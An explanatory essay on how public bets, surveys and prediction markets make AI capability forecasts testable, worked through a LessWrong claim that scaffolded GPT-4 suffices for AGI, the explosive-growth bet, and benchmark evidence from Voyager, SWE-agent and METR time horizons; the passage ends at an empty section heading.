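# Public bets, prediction markets and stated probabilities as tests of AI capability forecasts

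## What a public commitment to an AI forecast is

A public commitment to an AI forecast is a dated, public prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, made with a probability, a stake or both, so that others can check it later. People make these commitments in comment threads, surveys, bets and prediction markets, where they trade contracts that pay out if a given event happens. The practice grew out of frustrating arguments about what AI will do years from now, which present evidence can't settle.

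### An exchange on LessWrong

One such argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-running interest in AI risk. Stephen Fowler (2023), a physics student, posted *Scaffolded LLMs* there on 16 June 2023. The post sets out some safety worries about programs built around large language models (LLMs), which produce text by predicting what comes next. It rests on what Fowler calls a very strong assumption, made for the sake of discussion, that such programs are a plausible and likely path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks.

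In the comments, a reader objected that if the claim was that scaffolding (the software around the language model) could reach AGI alone, it sounded "unlikely and unnecessarily strong", although the reader did expect AGI to involve some scaffolding. Fowler replied that it was "at least plausible (5-25%?)" that better scaffolding would produce general intelligence, or at least a self-improving "seed" that would eventually lead there. Fowler thought there was probably a lot of room for better designs, since the scaffolds of the day used rudimentary ideas and had few moving parts. The reader agreed that scaffolding could go a long way, but would be "very surprised if GPT4 as core model was enough". GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model at the time and about three months old. Another participant then left a one-sentence comment "to make a public prediction" that GPT-4, with the proper scaffolding,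 would be enough for about human-level AGI, and gave this more than 50% confidence.

Fowler wrote thousands of words on the premise that this path was likely, but when a reader pressed the point, Fowler gave it a chance of one in four at most. The post is therefore easy to misread as a forecast, and quoting its premise as a prediction would have badly misrepresented Fowler's view.

The two numbers are also about different events, but they still conflict. If GPT-4 plus scaffolding is enough, then improved scaffolding has produced general intelligence, so the GPT-4 claim is a special case of the one that Fowler put at 5 to 25% and can't be more likely than it. Anyone who puts the GPT-4 claim above 50% therefore has to put the general claim above 50% too, which is at least twice Fowler's figure. "Very surprised" presumably means a probability well under 50%, but the reader never said how far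 under.

### Scaffolding, core models and AGI

Fowler uses Beren Millidge's definition of a scaffolded LLM, in which an ordinary program wraps around a language model and chains together multiple calls to it. The language model inside is the core model. The simplest scaffold in the post adds "Let's think step by step" to the end of each question, and even that improves the answers.

AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023, does much more. A diagram in *AGI prediction* (2023) shows its loop. One component writes a prompt and sends it to the model. The model replies, the program saves what it has learned to a memory store, and the component uses those memories to write the next prompt. Nobody retrains the model; only its input changes. Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft, writes small scripts and reuses them later. *What is scaffolding* reports that Voyager, with GPT-4 as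 its core model, could make a diamond pickaxe from scratch. Most people now call such systems AI agents, though Raemon points out in *AI "Agent" Scaffolds* that they don't obviously have goals of their own.

The prediction that GPT-4 "with the proper scaffolding" would be "enough" doesn't specify how much of the work the scaffold may do. One commenter on *Scaffolded LLMs* disliked the term itself, comparing it to calling a computer program a "scaffolded system call", after the requests that a program sends to the operating system, even though the program determines what the whole does. Fowler points out in a footnote that an LLM can imitate a NOR gate, a circuit element that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 0. Engineers can build any logic circuit out of NOR gates, so a scaffolded LLM can technically do "anything", though ridiculously inefficiently. Taken literally, then, the prediction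 is trivially true, because GPT-4 with the proper scaffolding could compute whatever a human-level AI computes. The person who made the prediction surely meant a system that people could build and afford to run, with GPT-4 doing most of the thinking, but the comment doesn't say so.

"AGI" is just as ambiguous. Some people on LessWrong use it for a machine that can reason about a wide variety of problems and learn new things, a definition GPT-4 more or less met without scaffolding. Others reserve the word for a machine capable of wiping out humanity. The Future Fund, a grantmaker, defined it as being reached when, for any job a human can do, some program can do it for $25 an hour or less. The commenter had already won under the loosest of these definitions before posting, but still had nearly everything to prove under the Future Fund's.

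### Calibration

Even if everyone had agreed on the terms, it wouldn't be obvious what "more than 50%" commits a person to, because neither outcome contradicts a probability of 60%. People instead check calibration, which is whether the things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

If a forecaster gives 70% to each of ten unrelated claims about AI and about seven come true, the forecaster looks well calibrated. If only three come true, the forecaster was probably overconfident, and if all ten do, probably underconfident. But luck matters a lot with so few claims. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time.

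A single claim gives little evidence of how good a forecaster is. Someone who says 60% expects to be wrong four times in ten, so one miss counts little against them, though a miss at 95% would count much more. The probability in the GPT-4 comment, "more than 50%", could mean 51% or 95%, so it is unclear how much a failure should count against the forecaster.

### Forms of commitment, from cheap to costly

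The easiest thing a forecaster can do is make a dated statement. On 5 June 2023, *AGI prediction* made the "bold prediction" that once an unambiguously general AI exists, people will look back at AutoGPT and recognise that the necessary pieces were already there. The prediction has no probability attached, so it falls a little short of a commitment in the sense used here. It is also very safe, because nobody can say it failed until such an AI exists, which may never happen.

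Even a written record can change. In a copy of *Scaffolded LLMs* on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, the author is "95% certain" of having overlooked some safety issues. On LessWrong, the wording is "very certain". The LessWrong text also corrects several slips, so it is probably the later version, which would mean that a phrase replaced the number. The change matters little here because the sentence was only a modest caveat, but it would matter more in a bolder claim.

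Adding a probability to a forecast lets other people see how wrong the forecaster was and check calibration across many forecasts, but it does little good unless the event is clear. Another participant in the thread under *Scaffolded LLMs* was fairly optimistic about making such systems safe and still had "something like a vague 50% chance of failure". That estimate is honest and gives a sense of the person's mood, but nobody could later judge it right or wrong.

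In a survey, everyone answers the same questions, so a reader can compare two people directly, without working through special cases as the LessWrong numbers required. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning and security, put about 30 questions to anyone who wanted to answer. Half are yes/no questions that ask for a probability. The other half ask for a range that the forecaster is 90% sure will contain the answer, which gives another check on calibration, since about nine in ten of those ranges should contain it. Carlini gives each participant a permanent link to their answers and offers to email them a reminder of what they said every January from 2026 to 2030. Answers are anonymous by default, so a survey can put less of a forecaster's reputation at risk than a signed comment does, and ranking types of commitment by how much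 the forecaster risks is therefore only rough.

A person who bets against a named opponent loses money if wrong. Nobody in the LessWrong thread proposed a bet, but suppose the commenter had staked $100 against Fowler's $100 that GPT-4 would prove to be enough. At a private probability of 60%, the commenter would expect to make 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $100 = $20 on average. Fowler, at 25% or less, would expect to make at least $50, so both should want the bet. At 51%, the commenter's expected profit would be only $2, which is hardly worth the effort of writing down the terms. An offer to bet therefore gives some idea of how far above 50% a person's probability is. Betting would also have forced the two of them to agree on what AGI means and when the bet ends.

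On a prediction market the opponent can be anyone, so a trader usually can't ask what they know and decline if the answer is worrying, as someone betting against an acquaintance could. The seller may have spent the past month building GPT-4 agents, and a trader who thinks the price is far too low has to consider that possibility before buying.

Markets also tie up money. Suppose a contract's price implies a 3% chance of an event that a trader is certain won't happen. The trader pays 97 cents for the "no" side and collects a dollar when the question settles. If that takes a year, the return is about 3%. A savings account may do as well, so the trader may reasonably leave the price alone even though it is too high. A participant in *AllAmericanBreakfast's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread, observed that markets seem never to go below about 3%, but thought a price of 9% was different. A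 winning bet against a 9% event returns nearly 10% over a year, and Polymarket was paying holders about 4% a year on top of that. The cost of tying up money probably doesn't fully explain why traders would leave the price at 9%.

### Why people ask for commitments

Carlini gives two reasons. The first is that AI moves so fast that people forget what they thought was impossible a few years ago, and what they thought would be easy and still isn't done. The second is that confident people avoid claims that somebody could refute. They will say that AIs can never reason, but not that an AI will never beat a human at Go. Optimists likewise promise AIs as smart as PhDs without naming an exam that an AI will pass. Carlini adds that many people with very confident opinions today would have been equally confident five years earlier, and completely wrong.

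Others want a record so they can find out whom to trust. In October 2022 a LessWrong reader saved a post to the Internet Archive because it argued that strong general AI was coming soon. The reader wanted the copy to serve as evidence if the forecast failed over the next 5 to 15 years, and encouraged everyone to save similar posts so that people would know who had claimed what and whom to take seriously or avoid.

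The call drew two objections, both with some merit. One participant pointed out that such a record separates people whose predictions came true from people whose predictions didn't, but leaves out everyone who never made any. The participant doubted that people who made no predictions are more trustworthy than those who were wrong, at least when those who were wrong had given plausible arguments. If readers avoid everyone with a failed forecast, experts are safest making no forecasts.

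The post's author raised the other objection, about incentives. The author was willing to lose reputation over something they should have known, or to pay a lost bet. But the reader had also said that forecasters should answer for the harm their errors did to society, and society, unlike the other side of a bet, had not offered to pay anything if the forecast came true. The author feared that under such a rule people would stop saying things in public that might be wrong, and that in the extreme case, seismologists would be arrested. The reader replied that nobody would have to pay anything, and that forecasters who turned out to be right would earn respect and be listened to.

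After GPT-4 came out, someone suggested in the comments that AGI had arguably arrived and that the post's author might deserve the win. The reader who had archived the post disagreed, because the author had defined strong AGI clearly and GPT-4 didn't meet the definition. Arrival in 2023 would also have fit the forecast poorly, since by the reader's account the author had given AGI before 2025 a chance of less than about 5%. The author agreed with the reader.

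## Wording a claim so that it can be judged

Few claims about AI define their terms as clearly as that post did. Before anyone can grade or bet on a vaguer claim, someone has to write its resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the forecast event has happened.

### What the criteria have to fix

A claim first needs a clearly defined event. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* for 2026 ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether that prediction can be graded, notes that it is the only one of the nine without a definition. Lee compares it with the forecast of LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, which counts an AI as AGI if it beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The panel's median date is 2050. Some of the 23-year gap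 surely reflects real disagreement about AI, but nobody can tell how much, because Benaich may have had a far easier target in mind.

The criteria also need a source that settles the question. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a yearly contest with the forecasting site Metaculus. The blog's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* gives "Will 2027 be especially hot?" as an example of a bad question. The better version asks whether a named NASA dataset will rank 2027 as the warmest year on record. An earlier contest had a question about AI-created songs, and a reader of the blog wondered whether it covered a human composition sung by an AI, or a song for which an AI had drafted some lyrics. The reader's estimates ranged from about 80% down to 5%, depending on the answer. The rules were one click away, but people who read only the headline could have been forecasting different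 things.

A deadline such as "by 2025" is ambiguous because it can mean before 2025 starts or before it ends. On Manifold, a site where people trade forecasts for play money, the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had "by 2025" in its title until July 2024, when the wording became "by the end of 2025". The description listed 2025 as a qualifying year, but a trader who read only the title could have thought the 2025 olympiad came too late to count and left it out of their forecast.

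In a claim about AI, the allowed resources matter as much as the task. On a Manifold market about when an AI would reach 85% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, a participant argued for NO even though OpenAI's o3 had passed 85%, because the run had cost far more than the rules allowed. Scaffolding can matter even more than money. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on a newer version of the test, for $26,000, in the organisation's standard harness (the scaffolding in which it runs the test). In a different harness, it scored 99.9%. A forecast that "GPT-6 will reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3" would be true or false depending on the harness, which most forecasters wouldn't think to mention. Attempts and human help need limits too, since an AI that succeeds once in a thousand tries, with a person picking out the good answer, is much less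 useful than one that succeeds the first time. The LessWrong claim that GPT-4 would be enough with "proper scaffolding" set no limits.

Finally, someone has to judge the claim, and the rules have to cover what happens if the evidence never arrives. Manifold's *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* has an unusually careful fallback. If no AI had out-forecast the community and no negative result had come out in the last quarter of 2025, the market's creator would settle the market at their own probability that an existing AI could do so after four months of work by one engineer. The creator also promised not to trade, which removes the most obvious reason to bias that number.

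### The growth bet, clause by clause

A bet from August 2026 shows how much wording it can take to define a seemingly simple event. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed it on X on 14 August, and within two days five people had agreed on terms, which they published as *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total on very fast US growth by the end of 2033, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, the fast-growth side breaks even on average if it has a 20% chance of winning. *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, judged the disagreement genuine and sided with Moll.

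In short, MacAskill, who bet on fast growth, wins against Moll if US real GDP per capita reaches at least 15% above its previous peak by the end of 2033. Under the full terms, the "previous peak" for any given quarter is the highest figure recorded up to one year earlier, so the economy has to gain the whole 15% in roughly a year. If "previous peak" meant the level when the bet was made, ordinary growth of 2% a year would put GDP per capita about 16% above it by late 2033, and MacAskill would win without any help from AI.

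The test measures growth from the old peak rather than from the same quarter a year before, so that recovery from a recession doesn't count. If output per person fell by 15% and then recovered completely within a year, it would have grown by almost 18% from the bottom, but it would only be back where it started. Measuring from the peak also makes the test a little stricter than the phrase "15% in a year" suggests, because an economy that is still in a slump has to return to its old peak before any growth counts.

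The terms name a quarterly data series from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) that is adjusted for inflation and for the seasons. Without the inflation adjustment, a year of rapidly rising prices could win the bet. Naming the series prevents the losing side from choosing another that favors it. But if AI makes many services both better and cheaper, measured real growth will depend a good deal on how BEA statisticians handle the hard problem of adjusting for quality, and the parties have in effect agreed to accept their decisions.

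The population clause requires that output per person be calculated using only humans, even if official statistics someday count AI systems too. Suppose output rose by 20% while the government added 100 million AIs to a population of 340 million. Output per "person" would then fall by about 7%, and the fast-growth side would lose during the boom it had predicted. Metaculus has faced the same issue and asks about world GDP per capita after AGI twice, once counting only biological humans and once including digital humans. The negotiation record links the humans-only clause to a post by MacAskill and the recession clause to one by Moll, so each man seems to have spotted the loophole that would have cost him money.

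The BEA revises its figures, and the close-call rule keeps a first estimate that changes a month later from deciding a bet of this size. If a release puts growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for that quarter's third estimate and use it instead. They don't wait if the figure is outside that range. A first reading of 15.6% wins the bet even if a revision later lowers it to 14.9%, because the terms bar anyone from reopening a settled bet. This is slightly unfair to the no-growth side, but if settled bets could be reopened, nobody could ever be sure the bet was over.

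A qualifying quarter also settles the bet at once, so a crash in 2032 can't cancel a boom in 2030. The winners also get their money years sooner, which matters if growth will make everyone rich, because the money would be worth less to them later. If no quarter has qualified when the BEA first publishes its figure for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034, the other side wins.

Under the last clause, a neutral arbiter will decide if the result is disputed or ambiguous, for instance because the BEA has dropped the series. The weakest point of the terms is that they leave the choice of arbiter for later. By the time the two sides need an arbiter, up to $240,000 will depend on whom they choose. They would have found it easier to agree on a name in August 2026, when neither knew which side a dispute would favor.

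The bet's title refers to "explosive AI-driven growth", but the criteria don't mention AI, so a boom with any other cause would also meet them. "Explosive" doesn't have its usual meaning either. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used the word for growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year. The parties presumably left out causes on purpose, since economists could argue for decades about what caused a boom. The omission makes little difference, because few people expect US output per person to jump 15% in a year for any reason other than AI.

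### Four tests and one Atari game

Growth in GDP is at least a single number. The Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI, open since January 2020, tries to capture generality by bundling several tests together. As set out in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version from before the word "weakly" entered the title, a single system has to do all of the following:

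- reliably pass a Turing test (in which judges try to tell it from a human) of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
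- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified" enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This stops a developer from qualifying with four specialist programs joined together. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author chooses two AI experts and the three of them vote.

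Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (February 2026) relayed a tally by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI. By Mollick's count, GPT-4.5 had met the Turing test item, GPT-3 the Winograd item and GPT-4 the SAT item, so only the Atari game was left. The question requires one system to meet all four items, and the tally credits three different systems, so strictly the question is not three quarters of the way to a YES. Still, it's hard to believe that the SAT or Winograd item is keeping the question open.

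*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blog post about testing an OpenAI agent, argues that the question has seemed settled in spirit since 2020, when GPT-3 and the game-playing system Agent57 appeared, and that an obscure requirement about a 1984 video game is keeping it open. AI companies have little commercial reason to make a language model learn *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours, so the date the question resolves may depend partly on when someone decides to try.

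The game has some merit, though, because it tests whether a system can learn something unfamiliar from limited experience, which people do all the time. The other three items mostly test what a system already knows. If current models can't learn the game this way, the question has revealed what is arguably a real gap in their generality.

Bundling several tests into one question makes the forecast hard to interpret. The question can't resolve YES until the last test is passed, so the probability of a YES by any date is at most that of the hardest test. If each of four independent tests had an 80% chance of being passed by some date, the chance that all four would be passed by then would be only about 41% (0.8⁴). Success at one test makes success at another more likely, so the true figure would be higher, but it couldn't exceed 80%.

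When a trader set up Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus community expected weakly general AI on 18 October 2025. When that month came, the median forecast on the Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), was 17 October 2027. Forecasters had moved it to June 2028 by June 2026, and later in 2026 they moved it back to 3 September 2027, with the question still open. These dates are a misleading record of how fast AI is advancing, because some of the movement probably reflects changing expectations about the question's Atari requirement.

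### A market that nobody could settle

Metaculus at least wrote down its tests in advance. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be capable of recursive self-improvement?* began with the much looser question of whether GPT-5 could improve itself repeatedly with "a minimal amount" of prompt engineering or scaffolding, if it improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3.

As traders took an interest, the creator added clarifications. Small gains that soon leveled off would not count. External code and memory systems were allowed, so the model didn't have to rewrite its own weights. The improvement had to run through several steps, with later versions demonstrably better at making further improvements. Someone also had to be able to demonstrate all this with less than 3% of the computation used to train GPT-5. These rules are sensible, but a limit on computation can easily decide the outcome, and anyone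 who traded before it appeared had bet on a slightly different question.

The creator's forecast shows how much the allowances matter. In *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?*, a LessWrong post that accompanied the market, the creator was about 95% confident that the process would work for at least a few rounds, given more engineering effort and more computation. For the market, the creator allowed less of both to make the outcome less certain. In spring 2025, before GPT-5 came out, Manifold traders put the harder version at 14%. In conversation, people could describe either number as "the chance that GPT-5 can improve itself".

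Clarifications couldn't supply the evidence either. When a commenter on *Will GPT-5 be able to self-improve?* asked how the public would know whether GPT-5 was improving itself, the market's creator conceded that it might have to end without a verdict. The market's first sentence also set a condition, that GPT-5 be as big a step as GPT-4, and the rules don't specify what happens if the condition fails. It may have failed, since Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from an AI safety organisation, found that AI progress that year, including GPT-5, had involved no very large jumps. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and six months later the market was still open, at 16%.

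Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* had none of these problems. It depended only on whether OpenAI called the model AGI on release, and it settled as NO on 8 August 2025, a day after the launch. It was easy to judge because it was about a company's public statements, but that also meant traders learned almost nothing from it about what GPT-5 could do.

### Making someone else's forecast falsifiable

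A market's creator can at least try to fix its wording, but it is harder to make someone else's forecast testable after they have published it. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The company has also described this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a vivid phrase that doesn't specify a test.

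Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, turns the description into three abilities that powerful AI should have. It should be able to fully, or almost fully, automate AI research and development, and do the same for the remote part of scientific research at any given company or lab in most relevant fields. It should also be able to automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though not necessarily all at once, since there might not be enough computing power. The paper counts the forecast as clearly falsified if AIs obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, a generous reading of "early 2027". It puts the chance of powerful AI by then at about 6%.

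The author also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. In its blog post, the company wrote "we expect", which sounds like more than 50%. In its actual submission to the government, it wrote "could emerge as soon as", which might mean 25%. The author settled on about 50%. But as with the GPT-4 comment, the forecaster never gave a probability, and how much a miss should count depends on that probability.

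The rewrite has gaps too. If AIs can automate AI research by July 2027 but can't do most office work, the forecast is neither clearly false nor clearly true. The best evidence may also be inside AI companies, which can choose not to release their strongest models, and the post doesn't name anyone to settle disputes. These problems are smaller than those in the original wording, and the author invited corrections from anyone who thought the reading was unfair.

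Whoever grades a loosely worded claim has to choose how to read it. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a widely read essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The essay's claim about AI secrecy could mean that only the very best models would stay proprietary, which held up, or something broader, which didn't. The grader chose the broader reading because the essay's policy conclusions depended on it, and said so. That choice seems right, but another grader could have defended the opposite mark.

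As of early December 2026, the Anthropic forecast has almost seven months to run, and the evidence has moved in its favour. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected slower progress than occurred. In November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, pointed to a securities filing in which Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Later that month, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of a superintelligent system that can fully automate AI research arriving in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". That estimate covers the whole year, so it is compatible with a 6% chance by the end of June, but 6% looks lower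 now than it did in 2025.

Anthropic's forecast could easily miss its deadline and still be closer to the truth than most of its critics were. If powerful AI arrived in October 2027, the forecast would fail under Redwood's criteria, even though Redwood's author had thought such systems only plausible within five years.

### Precise proxies and broad judgements

A proxy is a measurable event that stands in for a vaguer claim, and opponents can accept it without trusting each other. Moll and MacAskill only have to read a number off a government website, so they don't need to agree on what transformative AI is or whose opinion counts. A proxy also lets people work out odds, because they can look up how often the number has moved by the required amount before.

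Tying a claim to a benchmark score doesn't guarantee that the score will keep its meaning. GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on a test with "AGI" in its name, but Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the test's makers don't regard saturating it as proof of AGI. Manifold's *When will an AI system complete 3 autonomous self-improvement cycles* shows that even a carefully worded question can miss what it was meant to capture. It counts an AI as recursively self-improving if the AI chooses and makes changes to itself three times in a row without human help, gaining at least 5% on a standardised benchmark each time. These criteria are far easier to check than those of the GPT-5 market. But three gains of 5% compound to only about 16%, so a system that went from 50 points to 58 could qualify, and hardly anyone who worries about runaway self-improvement has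 such a small gain in mind.

With a broad criterion, a judge can reject such hollow wins and recognise real ones that nobody foresaw, but everyone then has to trust the judge. The Manifold market on weak AGI left the verdict partly to "industry experts", and one person refused to bet on those terms because they considered such experts biased. A named panel, like the one Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage chose for their bet, at least lets people decide beforehand whether they trust its members. Rules that leave room for interpretation also attract people who exploit it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that prediction markets are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria".

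A small Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, illustrates both problems. Traders bet on whether the first system to meet Metaculus's stricter AGI criteria will really be an AGI, and they put the probability that the criteria are too weak at 76%. The market resolves on whether its creator feels comfortable calling the system AGI, so anyone betting that the criteria fall short has to rely on one person's judgement instead.

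For a bet between people who distrust each other, the proxy is usually the better choice, with a judge for whatever it doesn't cover. The growth bet does roughly this, but doesn't name its judge. For a question as broad as general intelligence, several separate proxies would probably work better than a bundle. If Metaculus had asked about its four tests separately, it could have settled some of them years ago and shown that the remaining disagreement was about a video game. Separate questions would have dropped the requirement that a single system pass all four tests, but a fifth question could have covered that.

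## The claim that GPT-4 with scaffolding is enough, put to the test

Separate questions can also make testable the LessWrong prediction that GPT-4, with the proper scaffolding, would be enough for about human-level AGI. They have to specify more than in Metaculus's case, because the comment left nearly everything undefined.

### Why nobody can judge it as written

The comment claims that a certain kind of scaffold exists. One working example would prove this, but failed attempts can't disprove it, because an untried scaffold might still work. The word "proper" makes the claim even harder to test, since anyone can dismiss a failure by saying the scaffold wasn't the proper one.

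A deadline would fix most of this, because people could then check whether anyone had built the scaffold by that date. The comment has none, so the commenter could never have lost a bet on its terms.

"About human level" could mean the level of a typical adult or of an expert, on most tasks or all, at any speed and price. "More than 50%" is almost as vague, since it could mean 51% or 99%.

Even "GPT-4" is ambiguous. On 27 June 2023, eleven days after Fowler's post, OpenAI was due to switch the name "gpt-4" from the original March version to a newer one. GPT-4 Turbo followed in November and could take in about four times as much text at once as the largest earlier version. A scaffold that worked with GPT-4 Turbo might not have worked with the model people were arguing about in June.

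### Three questions that somebody could have settled

Suppose the commenter had agreed to these rules. The core model is the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and nobody retrains it. The scaffold calls no other language model. Voyager, the Minecraft agent, gave some routine jobs to the cheaper GPT-3.5, which was harmless, but if a scaffold gave its hard jobs to a stronger model, its success wouldn't show that GPT-4 was enough. The builders finish the scaffold before they see the test, so they can't write the answers into it. The deadline is the end of 2025, which gives them two and a half years.

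Under those rules, the prediction could become any of these questions:

- Will the system fix at least half of the problems in SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, with one attempt at each?
- Will the system have a time horizon of at least eight hours? A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes half the time.
- Will a panel of five office managers, named in advance and not told who did the work, judge the system at least as good as a competent office worker on 15 of 20 ordinary office tasks? If no panel meets, the question is void.

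The benchmark question is the easiest to judge. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collects 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 popular Python projects. The AI gets a report and the project's code and writes a change, and the project's own tests check whether the change works. But the question covers very little of the original, general claim. A program that could only repair Python code would pass, even though a capable accountant would fail. The 50% threshold is also arbitrary, and nobody could have written this question in June 2023, because the benchmark came out that October.

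The time-horizon question relies on a method from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from a second or so to many hours, and ran AI agents on the same tasks. For each agent they then fitted a curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and it turns zero into 50%. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

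Eight hours, or one working day, is a compromise between much longer and much shorter horizons. Kwa and colleagues cite a proposal for a "1-month AGI", which would have to outperform most knowledgeable people who had 167 working hours for the task. When they applied their method to their own human testers, they got a horizon of about 1.5 hours. They consider that figure artificially low, partly because the pay scheme rewarded testers for giving up early on hard tasks.

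The time-horizon question at least tests whether a system can keep going on a long piece of work, but it covers mostly software, and the tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. A YES would therefore fall well short of proving the claim, but a NO would be more informative, because a system at about human level on most things should manage a day's programming about as often as a programmer does.

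The office question comes closest to what most people mean by human-level. The list might include arranging a meeting between six busy people by email, finding out why two spreadsheets disagree, and checking a month of expense claims against the receipts. But the question is less objective, because whoever writes the list can tilt the result. GPT-4 was much better at drafting letters, for example, than at chasing colleagues for a missing invoice. The managers might also recognise GPT-4's prose, and someone would have to pay them.

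All three questions have a more serious problem. They test whether anyone built a scaffold that made GPT-4 enough by a certain date, but the commenter claimed that it *could* be enough. If the right scaffold was possible but nobody built it, the benchmark and time-horizon questions would resolve NO even though the claim was true.

### What GPT-4 did with better scaffolds

The best early evidence for the commenter's claim was *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which came out weeks before the comment and used exactly the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It gave GPT-4 a component that proposed the next task, a library of programs that had already worked, and a loop that fed errors back so it could try again. In 160 rounds of prompting, the system found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods. It made diamond tools in one run out of three, while AutoGPT, which the team rebuilt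 around GPT-4 for comparison, never made them.

The scaffold accounted for much of Voyager's performance. When the researchers chose tasks at random instead of letting GPT-4 propose them, the number of items Voyager found fell by 93%. The core model mattered too: the system found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5. Minecraft also suited the method. Voyager received the state of the game as text and acted through ready-made commands, so it didn't have to interpret the screen or control its movements directly. It could also check its inventory to see whether a plan had worked. Even so, it sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game.

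GPT-4's early scores on SWE-bench were very low. Jimenez and colleagues tested the June 2023 version on a quarter of the problems, and it solved 1.74% even though they gave it the files that needed changing. GPT-4 Turbo, with a simple search program choosing the files, solved 1.31% of the full set. In both setups, the model wrote its answer from the text it was given and could not run code or look through the rest of the repository.

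In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo tools to search a project, read a file 100 lines at a time and edit it. A checker rejected edits that broke the code's syntax. They also tested the model with only an ordinary Linux shell.

| Scaffold around GPT-4 Turbo | Full SWE-bench (2,294 problems) | SWE-bench Lite (300 simpler problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple retrieval, no tools | 1.31% | 2.67% |
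| Linux shell only | not run | 11.00% |
| SWE-agent | 12.47% | 18.00% |

This is a more than ninefold improvement on the full set without any retraining, which supports those who expected scaffolding to help GPT-4 a lot. There is also evidence that scaffolds are easy to get wrong. One version of SWE-agent had a search tool that showed matches one at a time. GPT-4 Turbo tended to page through every match until it used up its budget or context window, and it solved 12.0% of the Lite problems, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

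METR's estimates are less favourable to GPT-4. METR first put the time horizon of the March 2023 version at 5.4 minutes and that of GPT-4 Turbo at 8.5. With more tasks and a new testing system, it revised these to 3.5 and 3.6 minutes (METR, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) criticises the measure but also estimates GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes using METR's method.

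Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes in *METR Time Horizons* that METR ran most models in one general-purpose scaffold. A better scaffold would presumably have raised GPT-4's time horizon, but going from 3.5 minutes to eight hours would have required about a 137-fold increase. For comparison, when METR ran a later model, GPT-4o, on the same tasks in its old and new testing systems, the horizon was 9.2 minutes in one and 6.0 in the other.

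METR had also tried to improve GPT-4 agents directly, by working on prompts, tools and extra computation. METR (2024) found that this had a smaller effect than OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. Post-training raised agents' success by 26 percentage points on a mixed set of fairly easy tasks, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Only METR's work counts as scaffolding, because post-training changed the core model.

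### Whether anyone can still try

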